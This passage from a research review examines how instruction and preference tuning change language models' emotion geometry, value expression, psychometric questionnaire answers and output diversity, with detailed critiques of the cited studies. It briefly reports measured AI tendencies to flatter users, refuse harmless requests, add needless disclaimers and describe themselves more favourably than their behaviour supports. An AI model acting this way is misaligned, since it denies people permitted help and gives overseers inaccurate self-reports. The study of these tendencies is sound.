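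Hollowell ran a similar test on 500 neutral dialogues. In the 27B model, tuning most reduced the match with nostalgia and several guilt-related emotions, such as regretful, remorseful and sorry. It most increased the match with resigned, docile and indifferent, and with anxious emotions such as nervous and uneasy. These changes correlated only weakly with those in the smaller Gemma models (.23 and .17) and at most weakly with those in Claude, so tuning does not appear to shift every model toward the same emotions.

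Some emotions also moved relative to the others. Hollowell aligned the valence–arousal plane of each base model with that of its tuned version and measured how far each emotion had shifted. In all three model sizes, regretful and guilty were among the six emotions that moved furthest, and remorseful was in the top thirteen. In the 27B model, vindictive, vengeful and spiteful moved most. The full rankings for the smallest and largest models correlated at .81, so the pattern is unlikely to be noise.

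Hollowell used a regression on seven self-conscious moral emotions to test whether tuning acts especially on moral emotions, and found no detectable effect. With so few emotions, the test could have missed even a large effect. Even if tuning does move a few emotions a long way, the dimension count can stay the same, because the other emotions still determine most of the variance.

One measure exceeded its floor. The arrangement of emotions was more stable across the later layers in the tuned models than in the base models. Almost all of this difference came from the final layer of the 27B base model, and it disappeared when Hollowell left that layer out.

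### Emotion categories in Llama and Gemma

Averages over 1,200 stories can hide how a model organises individual texts. In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) tested the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on shorter passages. One set had 80 passages with explicit emotion words such as "devastated". The other had 96 vignettes that Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote without such words. In a vignette about grief, a table is set for two. One plate is untouched, and a photograph and a small urn stand at the other place.

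Linear probes separated the emotional vignettes from neutral ones almost perfectly in all six models. They also identified which of eight emotions a vignette conveyed, with AUCs between .93 and .99. In each pair, the probes did slightly better on the base model than on the tuned one, for example .954 against .933 in Llama 1B. Base models thus already distinguish emotions using only the situation described. The embedding table can't fully explain this, since the emotion in a situation such as the one with the urn depends on how the details combine.

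Keeman then asked whether passages clustered by emotion, with grief in explicit words near grief in a vignette, or by type, with all vignettes together. The silhouette score measures this by comparing each passage's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the groups overlap. The last column of the table gives the layer where probes best identified emotions in the passages with explicit words.

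| Model | Clustering by emotion | Clustering by type of passage | Best layer for probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B base | .042 | .108 | 12 of 16 |
| Llama 3.2 1B tuned | .040 | .129 | 11 of 16 |
| Llama 3 8B base | .044 | .117 | 18 of 32 |
| Llama 3 8B tuned | .091 | .066 | 32 of 32 |
| Gemma 2 9B base | .089 | .072 | 33 of 42 |
| Gemma 2 9B tuned | .038 | .133 | 22 of 42 |

In Llama 8B, the base model grouped passages mainly by type and the tuned model mainly by emotion. Gemma 9B showed the reverse, and Llama 1B barely changed. Keeman concludes that tuning reorganises emotional information that the base model already has, and that the effect may depend on the model family.

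Keeman ran at least some of the geometric tests at the layer where each model's probes did best. If the clustering scores also come from those layers, then in both larger pairs, the version that groups by emotion was measured closer to the end of the network. The reversal could then reflect the depth of the layer as much as tuning. Comparing the base and tuned models at every layer would settle this.

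All of the clustering scores are also close to zero, and the samples were small. Keeman ran 48 tests of whether vignettes about the same emotion but different topics resembled one another, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Keeman estimates that the tests had only about a 20% to 40% chance of detecting effects of the size observed.

Hollowell tested the same Gemma 9B pair at the same layer in both versions and found the emotions arranged in nearly the same way. The two results are compatible because the silhouette score is sensitive to differences between individual passages, and averaging over many stories removes most of those differences. Neither study found that tuning merges emotions into a single good–bad distinction.

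### Values in one Qwen pair

Emotions are a convenient test because people have rated their valence, but tuning could change how a model judges values without changing its emotion vectors. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B Base with its instruction-tuned version on ten values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. They include power (status and control over people and resources) and universalism (concern for nature and the welfare of all people).

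In one test, the model was asked to analyse the criticism that prioritising a value can cause harm, and to discuss the value's downsides. GPT-4o then rated how far the response criticised or defended the value, from −2 to +2. The average for power fell from −0.67 in the base model to −1.35 in the tuned one, while the average for universalism rose from +0.15 to +0.58. The gap between the two averages grew from 0.82 to 1.93.

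Better instruction-following could explain why the tuned model criticised power more, since the prompt asked for criticism, but not why it also defended universalism more. Alternatively, the base model may have written less focused responses, which would get ratings closer to zero for every value and make its preferences look weaker than they are.

A wider gap is compatible with either more or fewer dimensions. Suppose tuning doubled the distance of every value's score from the average. The values would differ more but keep the same order, and the participation ratio would not change, because it doesn't depend on the overall scale of the eigenvalues. If tuning instead widened only the distinction between approved and disapproved values, that distinction would account for a larger share of the variance, and the number of dimensions could fall. If tuning separated values that the base model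 had treated alike, the number could rise. The averages for two values aren't enough to distinguish between these cases. Counting the dimensions would require each model's ratings of all ten values across many separate situations.

Another test gave almost the opposite result. Zhang and colleagues put both models in an emergency where they had to choose immediately between two values, without compromising. The researchers measured how much each value's priority rose or fell compared with the same conflict without the pressure. The priorities came from ratings on a 1-to-6 scale.

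| Value | Change under pressure, base | Change under pressure, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Power | +2.97 | +0.77 |
| Stimulation | +0.39 | −0.49 |
| Hedonism | +0.30 | −0.96 |
| Conformity | −1.34 | +0.40 |
| Universalism | −1.87 | +0.07 |

The base model shifted strongly from universalism toward power under pressure, and the tuned model shifted much less. Tuning made the balance between power and universalism depend less on the situation, but it also made the model's values differ more from each other when the model was asked to criticise them. Whether this counts as narrower values depends on whether one looks at variation across values or across situations.

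Both versions also expressed a value most strongly when asked to answer as someone who supported it, and least strongly when asked to answer as someone who favoured the competing value. The model's priorities could therefore be steered by prompting before instruction tuning. Zhang and colleagues compared only one pair of models, and they call the comparison exploratory.

### The whole representation through post-training

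The other comparisons use the overall spread of a model's activations, without selecting items about emotions or values. Li and colleagues provide the best evidence on individual training stages, because they had checkpoints from each stage of Tülu 3.1 8B, which the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama 3.1 8B. They measured the effective rank of the last layer's activations at the last token of each text.

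| Stage | What the model learns from | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning (SFT) | Example answers | Rises |
| Preference tuning (DPO) | Comparisons between answers | Rises |
| Reinforcement learning (RLVR) | Automatic checks of whether answers are correct | Falls |

The preference stage therefore spread the activations over more directions, whereas a general compression would have confined them to fewer. Li and colleagues attribute this to the DPO objective, which is equivalent to a contrastive loss with one positive and one negative example. The model has to separate the preferred answer from the rejected one, and earlier work on vision models found that contrastive training raises the effective rank.

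The only stage that lowered the effective rank used verifiable rewards and no human preferences. The fall might come from that kind of reward or from reinforcement learning in general, in which case RLHF might also lower the effective rank, even though DPO raised it. The Tülu models can't be used to test this, because their training had no separate stage of RLHF with a learned reward model.

Pretraining can also lower the effective rank. In OLMo and Pythia models, Li and colleagues found that effective rank collapsed rapidly early in training, expanded two- to threefold, and then contracted again. They reproduced these phases in a small mathematical model of next-token prediction. The late contraction disappeared when all tokens were equally common, or when the model had at least as many dimensions as vocabulary tokens. Neither condition involves approval or disapproval, so a fall in effective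 rank alone does not show that a model's values have narrowed.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) compared eight base models with ten tuned ones. For each prompt, Guda removed the part of the activation that points toward the predicted next token. Guda then used principal component analysis on the remainder to find the few directions in which the prompts differed most, and calculated their participation ratio. The ratio ranged from 2.9 to 7.2 in the base models and from 3.7 to 5.0 in the tuned models, excluding OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, which have no base counterpart in the study.

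The average ratio was 4.9 for the base models and 4.3 for the eight tuned ones, which suggests at most a modest compression. The clearest change is that the models became more alike on this measure, with the range narrowing from both ends. The base model with the lowest ratio must have gained dimensions in tuning, since no tuned counterpart had a ratio below 3.7, and the one with the highest must have lost some.

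The 224 prompts had little to do with values. They were 14 questions about arithmetic, logic, facts and language, each worded in 16 ways. Guda designed them so that the leading directions would reflect differences in wording. When the ten tuned models instead received the openings of varied short narratives, their average ratio rose from 4.0 to 13.6. This increase was far larger than the difference between base and tuned models.

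In *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA*, Kim (2026) studied a related kind of dimensionality, the number of principal components needed to reconstruct the activations inside each layer's feed-forward block, which processes every token separately. In several Qwen models, post-training changed how unevenly this number was distributed across layers by at most 10%. This shows that the layers kept their relative profile, but the number of dimensions they needed could still have fallen. For example, if three layers needed 40%, 60% and 50% of their available dimensions before tuning and 20%, 40% and 30% afterwards, the unevenness would be the same. The profile was less stable in a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the reasoning of its R1 model, where the unevenness fell by 26%.

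Most of the variance in a model's activations comes from things other than values, such as topic, language, grammar and format, so none of these three quantities measures the number of values. Suppose a model's activations vary equally along 1,000 directions, six of which separate different moral concerns. If tuning merged those six into one, the participation ratio would fall from 1,000 to 995, a half-percent change too small for any study of this kind to detect. A model could also gain dimensions while losing moral distinctions if it learned to distinguish many new answer formats.

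## What questionnaires show about tuning

Most of the dimension counts in the previous section describe a model's activations and could miss a change that affects only a few moral distinctions. Questionnaires ask about values and character more directly. A typical item is a statement such as "I worry about things", and the respondent picks a number to show how much they agree. Psychologists designed these questionnaires to measure differences between people, and researchers who give them to language models usually treat each model as one respondent.

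Researchers can use questionnaire answers to compare models with each other, or to check whether a single model gives similar answers to items about the same value or trait. A comparison between models leaves out whatever they have in common. If 50 models all valued kindness equally, kindness would not contribute to any component.

### One component across 45 questionnaires

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects including personality, moral values, anxiety and mindfulness. Each request contained one item, and the model had to reply with a single number. For each questionnaire, the researchers found the main pattern of differences among the models and scored each model on it. They then ran a principal component analysis on the resulting 50-by-45 table of scores.

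PC1 explained 47.1% of the variance, PC2 12.0% and PC3 6.8%. These shares give a participation ratio of about 4, out of a maximum of 45. With 50 models, PC1 would explain roughly 8% of the variance even if the 45 scores were unrelated, so chance can't account for 47.1%.

However, the percentages describe the summary scores, not the individual answers. For example, the HEXACO personality inventory has 100 items, and its main pattern accounted for only 28.9% of the variance in the models' answers. The final analysis left out the rest. An analysis of the individual answers would probably have found more dimensions.

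To interpret PC1, Plisiecki and colleagues had three psychology students rate the meaning of 300 items, 289 of which they could use. Items that described inner experience tended to correlate positively with PC1 (a standardised regression coefficient of .233), while items that make a person look good for agreeing tended to correlate negatively (−.406). Models that scored high on PC1 were therefore more likely to report things like overwhelming emotions, and models that scored low described themselves in more socially approved terms. How pleasant an item's content was had no clear effect once the regression included the other ratings, so PC1 is not simply a good–bad axis. The six ratings together explained only 22.1% of the variation in how items correlated with PC1.

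Some of the strongest correlations are hard to explain on this interpretation. The item "Criticism or scolding hurts me quite a bit" describes an unpleasant inner experience, but it correlated −.702 with PC1. It belongs to the BIS/BAS scales, a questionnaire on motivation that supplied seven of the ten most negative correlations. In the standard version of these scales, 1 means "very true for me" and 4 means "very false for me". If Plisiecki and colleagues kept that order, models at the high end of PC1 agreed with these items too. PC1 might then partly reflect how readily a model agrees with any statement.

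### What 50 tuned models can't show

Plisiecki and colleagues suggest, as an initial hypothesis, that PC1 comes from post-training, because developers may train models both to be agreeable and not to present themselves as human. They point out that this hypothesis has difficulty explaining why models from the same developer can score very differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.52 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.54, in a sample that ranged from −10.34 to 8.05.

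The sample contained no base models, and several training histories could have produced the same component. The base models may already have differed along this axis and kept those differences through tuning, or they may have been much alike until different tuning methods separated them. A change that tuning made equally in every model would not show up. Plisiecki and colleagues recommend testing their hypothesis on open models with saved checkpoints.

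*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compares how well base and tuned models predict the responses of 208,021 participants in hundreds of psychological experiments. Instruction-tuned versions of Qwen, Llama and Olmo models predicted the responses slightly less well than their base versions, by an average of 0.11 standard deviations. In Qwen models, the gap grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5.

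This result shows that post-training makes models less like people, but that can happen in many ways, and the result doesn't link the change to inner experience or social desirability. Further training also doesn't always have this effect. After researchers fine-tuned a model on data from human experiments, it predicted people's responses better, even in new tasks.

### Agreement regardless of content

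Many personality questionnaires include reverse-keyed items, for which agreement indicates less of the trait. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is a forward item and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed, so an anxious person should agree with the first and disagree with the second. Someone who agrees with both is probably responding to something other than the items' content.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used this to separate a model's trait from its response bias, a tendency to answer toward one end of the scale whatever the item says. They describe each answer as

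answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + error,

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the trait, b is the bias, and k is 1 for forward items and −1 for reverse-keyed ones. The trait moves the two kinds of answer in opposite directions, while the bias moves them in the same direction. If ρ is the correlation across respondents between their average forward answer and their average reverse-keyed answer, the bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the stable variation between respondents.

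For neuroticism, ρ was −.82 among 20,993 people and +.68 among 56 tuned models, so bias accounted for 9% of the variation in people and 84% in models. Across the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), the bias share was 9% to 16% in people and 81% to 90% in models. Five of the models gave the same number for every item, but the correlations stayed positive when Meyer and colleagues excluded them.

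Bias can also make a questionnaire look reliable. Meyer and colleagues compared 29 personality and risk-taking instruments. Models' answers to different items had an average correlation of .61 on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, but near zero on balanced ones. Across the instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated −.95 with consistency in models and −.41 in people.

The same bias could have enlarged the component in the 45-questionnaire study. Plisiecki and colleagues weighted items by the main pattern in the models' answers to each questionnaire, not by its scoring key. If models differ mainly in how readily they agree, all 45 scores would measure that readiness, even if half the items are reverse-keyed.

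A tendency to agree probably isn't the whole explanation. It should make items correlate positively with PC1, but "I usually remain calm without getting frustrated when things are not going smoothly" correlated −.651. The bias may also be weaker in that sample, which had more large commercial models. The ten proprietary models that Meyer and colleagues tested had about half the average bias of the open ones.

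Meyer and colleagues doubt that post-training causes the bias, because training models to please users should push them all toward agreement, and some leaned the other way. This fits evidence from other kinds of questions. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) analysed answers to more than 37,975 variations of questions and found a lean toward "no" in English, the opposite of the usual human tendency. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found strong biases toward "yes" in some models and "no" in others.

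Still, different tuning methods could push models in different directions, and Meyer and colleagues tested no base models. The logical-inference paper also cites a finding that RLHF makes models less sensitive to wording changes that bias people and more sensitive to changes that don't. Tuning may therefore change how a model responds to the form of a question, even if it doesn't create the bias.

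### Self-descriptions and probable responses

Consistent answers to a questionnaire could still be useful if they predicted what a model writes elsewhere. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested this on eight open models. They gave the models two questionnaires on Schwartz's ten values and two on the Big Five, one long and one short in each case.

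Song and colleagues then took 104 real requests for information or advice, each with five possible responses, many of which earlier research with human raters had linked to particular values or traits. They calculated the probability that each model would write each response, ranked the values and traits by the average log-probability of the responses linked to them, and compared these rankings with the questionnaire results.

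| Rankings compared | Average correlation, values | Average correlation, traits |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaires | .74 | .77 |
| Response probabilities and long questionnaire | .31 | .26 |
| Response probabilities and short questionnaire | .28 | .11 |

The questionnaire results matched each other much better than they matched the response probabilities. For people, though, questionnaire answers did help predict which of the same responses they found similar to their own thinking.

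Song and colleagues also used η² (eta squared) to measure how far the value an item was about determined a model's answer. η² is the share of the variance in item scores that lies between values rather than within them, so it would be 1 if every item about the same value got the same score. On the long values questionnaire, η² averaged .526, compared with about .23 for randomly assigned labels. The response probabilities showed no more structure than expected by chance.

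This null result doesn't rule out a modest effect of values, because the probability of a whole response also depends on its length and wording. The gap in the table remained when the researchers corrected for length.

One reason for the consistency is that questionnaire items often name what they measure. The models could usually identify the value or trait an item concerned, but they could almost never do so for the everyday responses. Song and colleagues therefore rewrote the items of the two long questionnaires to make the value or trait less obvious. For example, they changed "Is talkative" to "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say".

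When the personality items were rewritten, η² fell from .492 to .241. For the values items it fell only from .526 to .432, and the drop was not statistically significant (p = .078). The questionnaires also agreed better with the response probabilities after the rewriting. A model's traits therefore appear coherent partly because the model recognises what a question is about.

Asking a model to take on a role also had an uneven effect. When Song and colleagues told models to answer as, for example, an older or a left-wing person, the models' answers to the long values questionnaire shifted in roughly the same directions as real differences between such groups in Europe. The average cosine was .60 for these answers but −.03 for the response probabilities. A questionnaire can therefore make a model look more steerable than it is in ordinary use.

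### Base and tuned versions on the same items

Song and colleagues gave the values questionnaire to four base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Base models often fail to return a usable number, so the researchers recorded the probability of each numbered option instead. Both versions got the same plain prompts. The table shows η² before and after tuning.

| Model | Original items: base | Original items: tuned | Rewritten items: base | Rewritten items: tuned |
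|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | .485 | .642 | .476 | .367 |
| Gemma 3 4B | .194 | .523 | .457 | .546 |
| Gemma 3 27B | .490 | .748 | .463 | .449 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | .499 | .540 | .417 | .425 |
| Average | .417 | .613 | .453 | .447 |

With the original wording, tuning made every model's answers depend more on the value behind the item. With the rewritten items, this dependence did not increase on average. Tuning had a smaller effect on the rewritten items in all four pairs (p = .0625, the lowest value possible with four pairs). The personality questionnaire showed no consistent pattern.

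A higher η² is consistent with a model distinguishing many values or only a few. η² would be high if a tuned model gave each of the ten values its own distinct score. But it would also be 1 if the model made a single distinction, giving a 5 to every item about five approved values and a 2 to every item about the other five. One set of answers from each model isn't enough to distinguish these cases. Results from the rewritten items suggest that tuning changed how models respond to recognisable questionnaire language more than how they organise values.

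Tuning also made the models describe themselves more favourably. Scores for benevolence, universalism and agreeableness rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, by an average of 0.88 points. The corresponding scores in the response probabilities rose in seven cases and fell in five. Tuning changed the response probabilities in much the same way in all four pairs, with an average cosine of .78 between the changes, but these changes did not match those in the questionnaires. A rise in a model's questionnaire score for benevolence is therefore weak evidence about the values in its other writing.

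Stronger links between traits would be more direct evidence of compression, since they increase PC1's share of the variance. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared six base models with their tuned versions on the Big Five and a self-control questionnaire. The tuned models scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism. Their self-control scores were also more strongly associated with the other traits. The regression coefficient for conscientiousness rose from 7.6 to 12.3. Neuroticism had no detectable association with self-control in the base models, but its coefficient was −16.3 in the tuned models. Desirable traits tended to rise together in the tuned models, as one would expect from a general factor of good self-presentation.

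Part of this change could come from the tuned models answering less randomly. Random error in a trait score weakens its association with other scores. If only 40% of the variance in the trait score is stable, for example, the slope in a simple regression will be about 40% of its true size. The tuned models' scores varied significantly less across repeated runs for five of the six traits. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) likewise found that an 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned PaLM model gave more reliable personality scores than a 62-billion-parameter base version. A fair comparison would require correcting the associations for the reliability of the scores in both the base and tuned models.

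Neither of these comparisons separates instruction tuning from preference tuning. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) separates them for one model, Llama 2 7B, by comparing a version tuned with SFT to one tuned further with DPO. Most of the change in personality scores came from SFT, and DPO added little. This is evidence against preference tuning as the main source of the tuned personality, although it concerns the level of each trait rather than how the traits are related.

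### How much of a general factor survives

With balanced wording, a general factor can explain little of the difference between the models that Meyer and colleagues tested. If bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the stable differences between models on the Big Five, the content of the items can account for at most 10% to 19%, and that share would have to include any general tendency to claim good traits. This limit applies only to differences between models, so it does not rule out a favourable self-description that they all share.

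Language models' answers to a questionnaire written for them are consistent with a broad factor, but not with only one factor. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked 25 models about tendencies such as flattering users, refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. About half of the direct items were reverse-keyed. Five factors reappeared when Contreras split the data in half. The broadest described a good assistant and drew on 11 of the 12 tendencies covered. Another, guardedness, was almost unrelated to the rest.

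Even the good-assistant factor may reflect self-description more than behaviour. Its correlation with people's ratings of the models' responses was only .18, and the average across all five factors was .09. When Contreras used short scenarios to ask about the same tendencies, the models' ranking was unrelated to their ranking on the questionnaire.

Reverse-keyed items don't remove social desirability, because a model can agree with the flattering statements and reject the unflattering ones. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, controlled for it with forced choices between two statements that were about equally desirable but concerned different traits. Suppose a statement's appeal to a model is t + d·s, where t reflects the trait, s is the statement's desirability and d is how much the model wants to look good. The difference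 in appeal between two statements is then

(t₁ − t₂) + d(s₁ − s₂),

and the second part disappears if the statements are equally desirable.

Okada and colleagues had nine tuned models answer as 50 invented people with known personalities, first honestly and then to make the best possible impression. With ordinary ratings, the second instruction shifted all five traits in the desirable direction in every model, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant. With matched pairs, only four of the 45 shifts were significant, and most models' answers still correlated at least .50 with the personalities they were supposed to portray, though usually less strongly than with ratings.

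A general preference for desirable answers can therefore shift all five trait scores together, and the traits remain distinguishable when the format pairs equally desirable statements. But such pairs cancel the preference, so the small remaining shifts don't show that the models lack it. The models were also told to make a good impression, whereas Plisiecki and colleagues gave no such instruction. Giving balanced and desirability-matched versions of the 45 questionnaires to base models and their tuned versions would show how much of the 47.1% remains and at which stage of training it appears.

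## Whether less varied answers mean narrower values

After tuning, a model often gives nearly identical answers when asked the same question several times. Researchers call this loss of variety "diversity collapse", or "mode collapse" in older texts. It doesn't necessarily mean that tuning narrows the model's values, because a model can express one opinion in many ways or set out two opposing opinions in one stock answer. Most studies measure how much the texts differ rather than how many positions they take.

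### From a favourite number to controlled comparisons

In 2022, a post on an online forum about AI alignment reported that text-davinci-002, a tuned version of GPT-3, strongly favoured 97 when asked for a random number between 0 and 100. An untuned GPT-3 model spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. The tuned model also gave stock answers. When asked "Are bugs real?", it often replied that there was no single answer.

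The post at first blamed RLHF. OpenAI's documentation later showed that the company had used supervised training on examples written by people and on model answers that people had given the top rating. Human preferences had therefore shaped the model through the choice of examples, without reinforcement learning. A reply on the same forum reported that text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, showed no preference for 97. The base model's choices weren't consistently more varied than those of the tuned models across several prompts for random numbers.

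Readers objected that the RLHF model's poems were still strikingly alike, and that the reply had measured variety only one word at a time. The original post described a GPT model that OpenAI researchers had trained to write text with positive sentiment, and whose stories kept ending at a wedding party. A word-by-word measure could miss this repetition, because the model might have had many ways to word each sentence while still telling the same story.

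The first controlled comparisons gave different results about which stage of tuning made answers less varied. Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF reduced variety both for a single prompt and across prompts, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024), by Lake, Choi and Durrett, notes that SFT reduced variety less than RLHF did in that study. In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony and colleagues measured each step of a typical pipeline and found that SFT and reward-based training had different effects on the variety of next-word predictions and on the variety of whole answers. Other researchers attributed repetitive stories to DPO and repetitive reasoning to SFT.

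### Tracing variety through Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues wanted to separate the training method from the training data, which the earlier comparisons had not done. They used 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whose developers trained the same base model in three ways:

- The Think models reason step by step before answering. They went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.
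- The Instruct models answer directly. They went through the same three stages with different data.
- The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, programming, mathematics and stories. For the Think models, they compared only the final answers, without the reasoning. They converted each answer into a vector with a sentence-embedding model, and their main measure of variety is the average distance between pairs of vectors. Distance here is 1 minus the cosine, so the measure is 0 if all the answers have the same vector.

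One task used prompts from PRISM, a dataset chosen to test whether tuning imposes a single perspective on contested topics. The table shows how much variety changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Models and tasks | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, average of 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, average of 15 tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
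| RL-Zero, average of 15 tasks | no SFT | no DPO | −7 | 93% |
| Think, PRISM | −75 | −3 | +1 | 22% |
| Instruct, PRISM | −65 | −11 | −1 | 22% |
| RL-Zero, PRISM | no SFT | no DPO | −5 | 95% |

On the PRISM prompts, most of the variety disappeared during SFT, before either line of models had trained on comparisons between answers, and DPO removed little more. In some cases, DPO increased variety. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Instruct models regained 21 points during DPO and then lost 37 during reinforcement learning.

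The losses on PRISM are large, but they aren't specific to contested topics. The Think models lost slightly more variety on XSum, a news-summary task (80%), than on PRISM (78%), and they lost only 48% on WildBench, the other task that the researchers chose as a test of pluralism. The loss on PRISM may therefore have had nothing to do with values.

The researchers sampled every model at the same temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. This temperature was lower than the one recommended for the base model and reduced the base model's variety by 11% on average. At the recommended setting, the loss of variety is therefore a little larger than the table shows.

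### Why the training data matter

The Think and Instruct models both went through SFT, but with different examples. The Think models learned from about 2.3 million answers by two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models learned from a broader collection that included answers by several versions of GPT. SFT removed 62% of the variety in the Think models and 38% in the Instruct models, which suggests that the method alone doesn't determine the loss.

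The order of training strengthens the case, because the developers started the Instruct line from the Think model just after its SFT, when it had already lost most of its variety. A second round of SFT on the broader data restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. SFT therefore reduced variety with one dataset and increased it with another.

This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers, because the two datasets also differed in their prompts and format, and retraining a collapsed model may have its own effects. The recovery was also much weaker on PRISM, where the average distance between answers was .408 in the base model, .100 after the first round of SFT and .141 after the second. The second round therefore recovered only about 13% of the lost distance.

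Data from people can have a larger effect. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) had a language model simulate participants in a study about where security forces were deployed. Across 929 simulations, the original model produced only 19 combinations of beliefs, compared with 340 among the human participants. After fine-tuning on a small number of human responses, every version produced at least 200. The fine-tuned models' beliefs were also distributed much more like people's, which matters because random variation alone can raise the number of combinations.

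Neither result fully rules out preference tuning as a cause. The teachers for Olmo 3 were tuned models, and some of the GPT models had gone through RLHF. If preference tuning had made their answers more alike, SFT could have passed that similarity on to Olmo 3. The stage at which a model loses variety may therefore not be where the cause originated. The training objective can also concentrate a model's answers, as the earlier analysis of preference tuning showed.

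The Think and Instruct models also ended up with similar amounts of variety, though they lost it at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data affect when and how sharply variety falls, but not its final level. They suggest that raising this level would require changing the algorithm.

RL-Zero kept most of the base model's variety, but this is weak evidence about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its rewards targeted mathematics, programming, instruction-following and general tasks, and the study did not include classic RLHF, which uses a reward model trained on people's choices. The RL-Zero models may also have kept their variety partly because training changed them so little. They solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 93% for the final Think model. On PRISM, a GPT-4.1-mini judge preferred their answers to the base model's only 52%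 to 63% of the time, compared with more than 90% for the Think and Instruct models.

### Reasoning and wrong answers

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether the Think models' answers are so similar because writing out their reasoning leads them to the same answer each time. When the models were made to skip the reasoning, the average distance between answers on PRISM rose only from .091 to .102. They conclude that training built the sameness into the model's weights, and that users can't recover variety by turning reasoning off.

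The conclusion holds for most tasks but not for summaries. Without reasoning, the average distance rose from .161 to .323 on summaries of Reddit posts, close to the base model's .353, and it roughly doubled on the two news-summary tasks. Quality also fell sharply. In one of the news tasks, the share of the model's summaries that the judge preferred to the reference ones dropped from 98% to 50%. Much of the regained variety may therefore have come from bad summaries.

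Poor answers also inflate the variety of base models. A model that gets a sum wrong in five different ways has more varied answers than one that gets it right every time, and nobody would want the lost variety back. For six tasks with checkable answers, the researchers estimated how much of the fall remained when they compared only correct answers:

- about 83% on a test of following format instructions
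- 57% to 64% on mathematics
- 38% on MBPP, a programming test
- less than 10% on HumanEval, another programming test

Even among programming tests, the share of the lost variety that came from dropping wrong answers differed widely. That share can't be calculated for contested questions, because they have no answer key. The judge preferred the final Think and Instruct models' PRISM answers to the base model's more than 90% of the time, so some of the base model's variety was probably of little use. But this preference doesn't show whether the discarded answers contained a legitimate minority view.

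### Different wording and different positions

The researchers used three measures besides the average distance, and the four give conflicting results on PRISM. One counts distinct word sequences, relative to the number expected by chance in texts of the same length. Another, the contradiction score, uses a classifier to judge whether pairs of answers imply or contradict each other. It is near 0 if the answers imply each other, 1 if they are logically unrelated and above 1 if they tend to contradict each other. The last, the Vendi score, estimates the number of clearly different answers among the 16.

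| Measure on PRISM | Base | Final Instruct | Final Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct word sequences | .24 | .70 | .74 |
| Average distance in meaning | .408 | .090 | .091 |
| Contradiction score | 1.09 | 0.95 | 1.04 |
| Vendi score | 4.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Tuning roughly tripled the variety of wording but made the answers much more similar in meaning. Of the four scores, the contradiction score comes closest to measuring stance, and it hardly changed in the Think model. Karouzos and colleagues point out that a score above 1 could mean that the model takes different positions or that it is incoherent.

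They also interpret the Instruct model's score of 0.95 as a sign that its positions had become more uniform. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a small difference. The classifier was trained on single sentences, so the researchers compared answers sentence by sentence, pairing the first sentence of one with the first of another, and so on. PRISM answers averaged more than 700 words, and at that length, sentences in the same position will often be about different things. This pushes the score toward 1 whatever the answers' conclusions.

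Distance in meaning doesn't measure difference in stance either. An embedding model may place two essays about banning zoos close together because they discuss the same animals, laws and arguments, even if they reach opposite conclusions. Two essays that both favour a ban could be far apart if one is about animal suffering and the other about public money. Lake and colleagues quote an earlier finding that "semantic diversity is not always positively correlated with perspective diversity".

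The Vendi score can fall a lot without any loss of dimensions. It looks more like a count of dimensions because it is the effective rank of the table of cosines between the answers, but the calculation does not subtract the average answer. Suppose all 16 answers are equally far from each other. The Vendi score is about 5.5 if that distance is .408 and about 1.7 if it is .09. After centring, both sets have a participation ratio of 15, because the answers still differ from their average equally in 15 directions.

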